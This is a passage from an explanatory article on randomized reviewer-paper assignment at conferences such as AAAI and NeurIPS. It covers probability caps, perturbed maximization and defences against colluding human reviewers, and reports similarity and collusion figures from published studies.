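$$\text{maximise } \sum_{r,p}S_{rp}x_{rp}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r x_{rp}=\ell,\quad \sum_p x_{rp}\le u,\quad 0\le x_{rp}\le Q_{rp}.$$

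The caps apply only to the table, so each draw only has to respect the row and column limits, and a lottery always exists. A simplified version of Budish and colleagues' network algorithm makes the draw.

A cap of 0.5 on the probability of assigning any reviewer to any paper means that no reviewer has more than an even chance of getting a particular paper, whatever she bids. A paper with three reviewers then needs at least six candidates, some of them less suitable. On the ICLR data, the capped assignment kept 90.8 per cent of the highest possible total similarity. The caps also let organisers publish the scores and the algorithm afterwards without revealing who reviewed what, since nobody could identify a reviewer with more than 50 per cent confidence. Nobody knows which reviewers are cheating, so it is unclear how much manipulation the caps would prevent at a real conference.

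### Two reviewers on the same paper

If a paper has three reviewers, two dishonest ones can outvote the third, so organisers may want to limit the probability that two particular reviewers get the same paper. Jecmen and co-authors prove that finding the best lottery under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard.

The proof uses a matching puzzle. Given a list of permitted triples, each with a man, a woman and a house, can every house get one man and one woman so that everybody has a home and every resulting triple is on the list? In the proof, the people become reviewers who take one paper each, and the houses become papers that need two reviewers. Two reviewers may share a paper only if they and the paper form a permitted triple. An assignment exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

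The problem is easy if the organisers sort reviewers into separate groups, for example by university, and forbid two from the same group on one paper. Each group's places on a paper form part of that paper's column, so the constraints are a bihierarchy. If the probabilities for a group add up to at most one, the lottery can ensure that the paper never gets two of its members. In the ICLR data, with random groups of 15, this rule caused no loss beyond that from the 0.5 cap. Even with almost all reviewers in three large groups, the loss was only 0.9 per cent. Coauthors are harder to separate, because Ann may have written with Bob and Bob with Carl, while Ann and Carl have not written together.

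### Spreading the probabilities further

A cap on the probability of each pairing can leave some randomness unused. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two subjects, one with three papers and three reviewers and the other with two of each. Each paper needs one reviewer from its own subject, so the smaller subject requires a cap of at least 1/2. Under that cap, giving each reviewer in the larger subject a one-third chance of every paper scores the same in the linear programme as giving her a one-half chance of two of them. Standard software tends to return the second solution, which helps a cheat without improving the assignment.

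Their method, *perturbed maximization*, replaces $x_{rp}$ in the objective with a function that rises more slowly as $x_{rp}$ grows, such as $x_{rp}-\beta x_{rp}^2$. Three equally similar matches at probability one third each then score higher than one certain match. The maximum-entropy lottery instead keeps the probabilities fixed and randomizes more widely over the assignments that produce them. On bidding data from a 2015 conference, perturbed maximization matched capping alone on total similarity and on the highest probability of any match, and spread the remaining probabilities more widely.

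### Use at conferences

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used caps for several years. According to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress, AAAI used a cap of 0.52 and TPDP, a workshop on differential privacy, used 0.5. The organisers could also use the randomness to estimate how good the reviews would have been if similarity had been scored differently.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted perturbed maximization in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that it kept 98 per cent of the highest possible similarity and raised the number of reviewer–paper pairs with some chance of a match from 62,916 to 191,266. However, the organisers chose a cautious setting for the first trial, and the highest probability was 0.90, so a determined cheat could still succeed nine times out of ten. The conference used the same perturbed objective in 2025, according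 to *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

Their own method adds penalties to the objective when coauthors are likely to be assigned the same paper, or when two reviewers who bid on each other's papers are likely to get them. During the draw, it also favors steps that raise one coauthor's chance of getting a paper while lowering the other's, which makes it less likely that both get it. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, this reduced the number of coauthor pairs on the same paper from 199 to 26, with no change in similarity.

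AAAI had gone back to an assignment without randomness for 2025, then used the new method for 2026. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, compare it with the standard algorithm on the first round of reviews, which covered 22,495 papers:

| | Standard algorithm | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, share of the maximum | 100% | 97.2% |
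| Pairs of reviewers assigned to each other's papers after bidding for them | 950 | 0 |
| Pairs of coauthors on the same paper | 1,028 | 158 |

Some of those 950 pairs were probably innocent, since people in a small field often want to read each other's work. Honest bids still had a large effect on assignments, and more than half of the reviewers who bid on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on.

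Randomness may also make collusion harder to organise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models strangers who meet online and agree to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Once assigned the other's paper, neither gains anything by keeping the promise, because the other person decides how to review theirs, so the deal lasts only if people can detect and punish those who break it. Because bids are private, a partner who does not turn up as a reviewer may have broken the deal by not bidding, or may have bid and lost the draw. A more random assignment makes the second explanation more believable. The evidence comes from a model and a simulated conference, not from records of real collusion.
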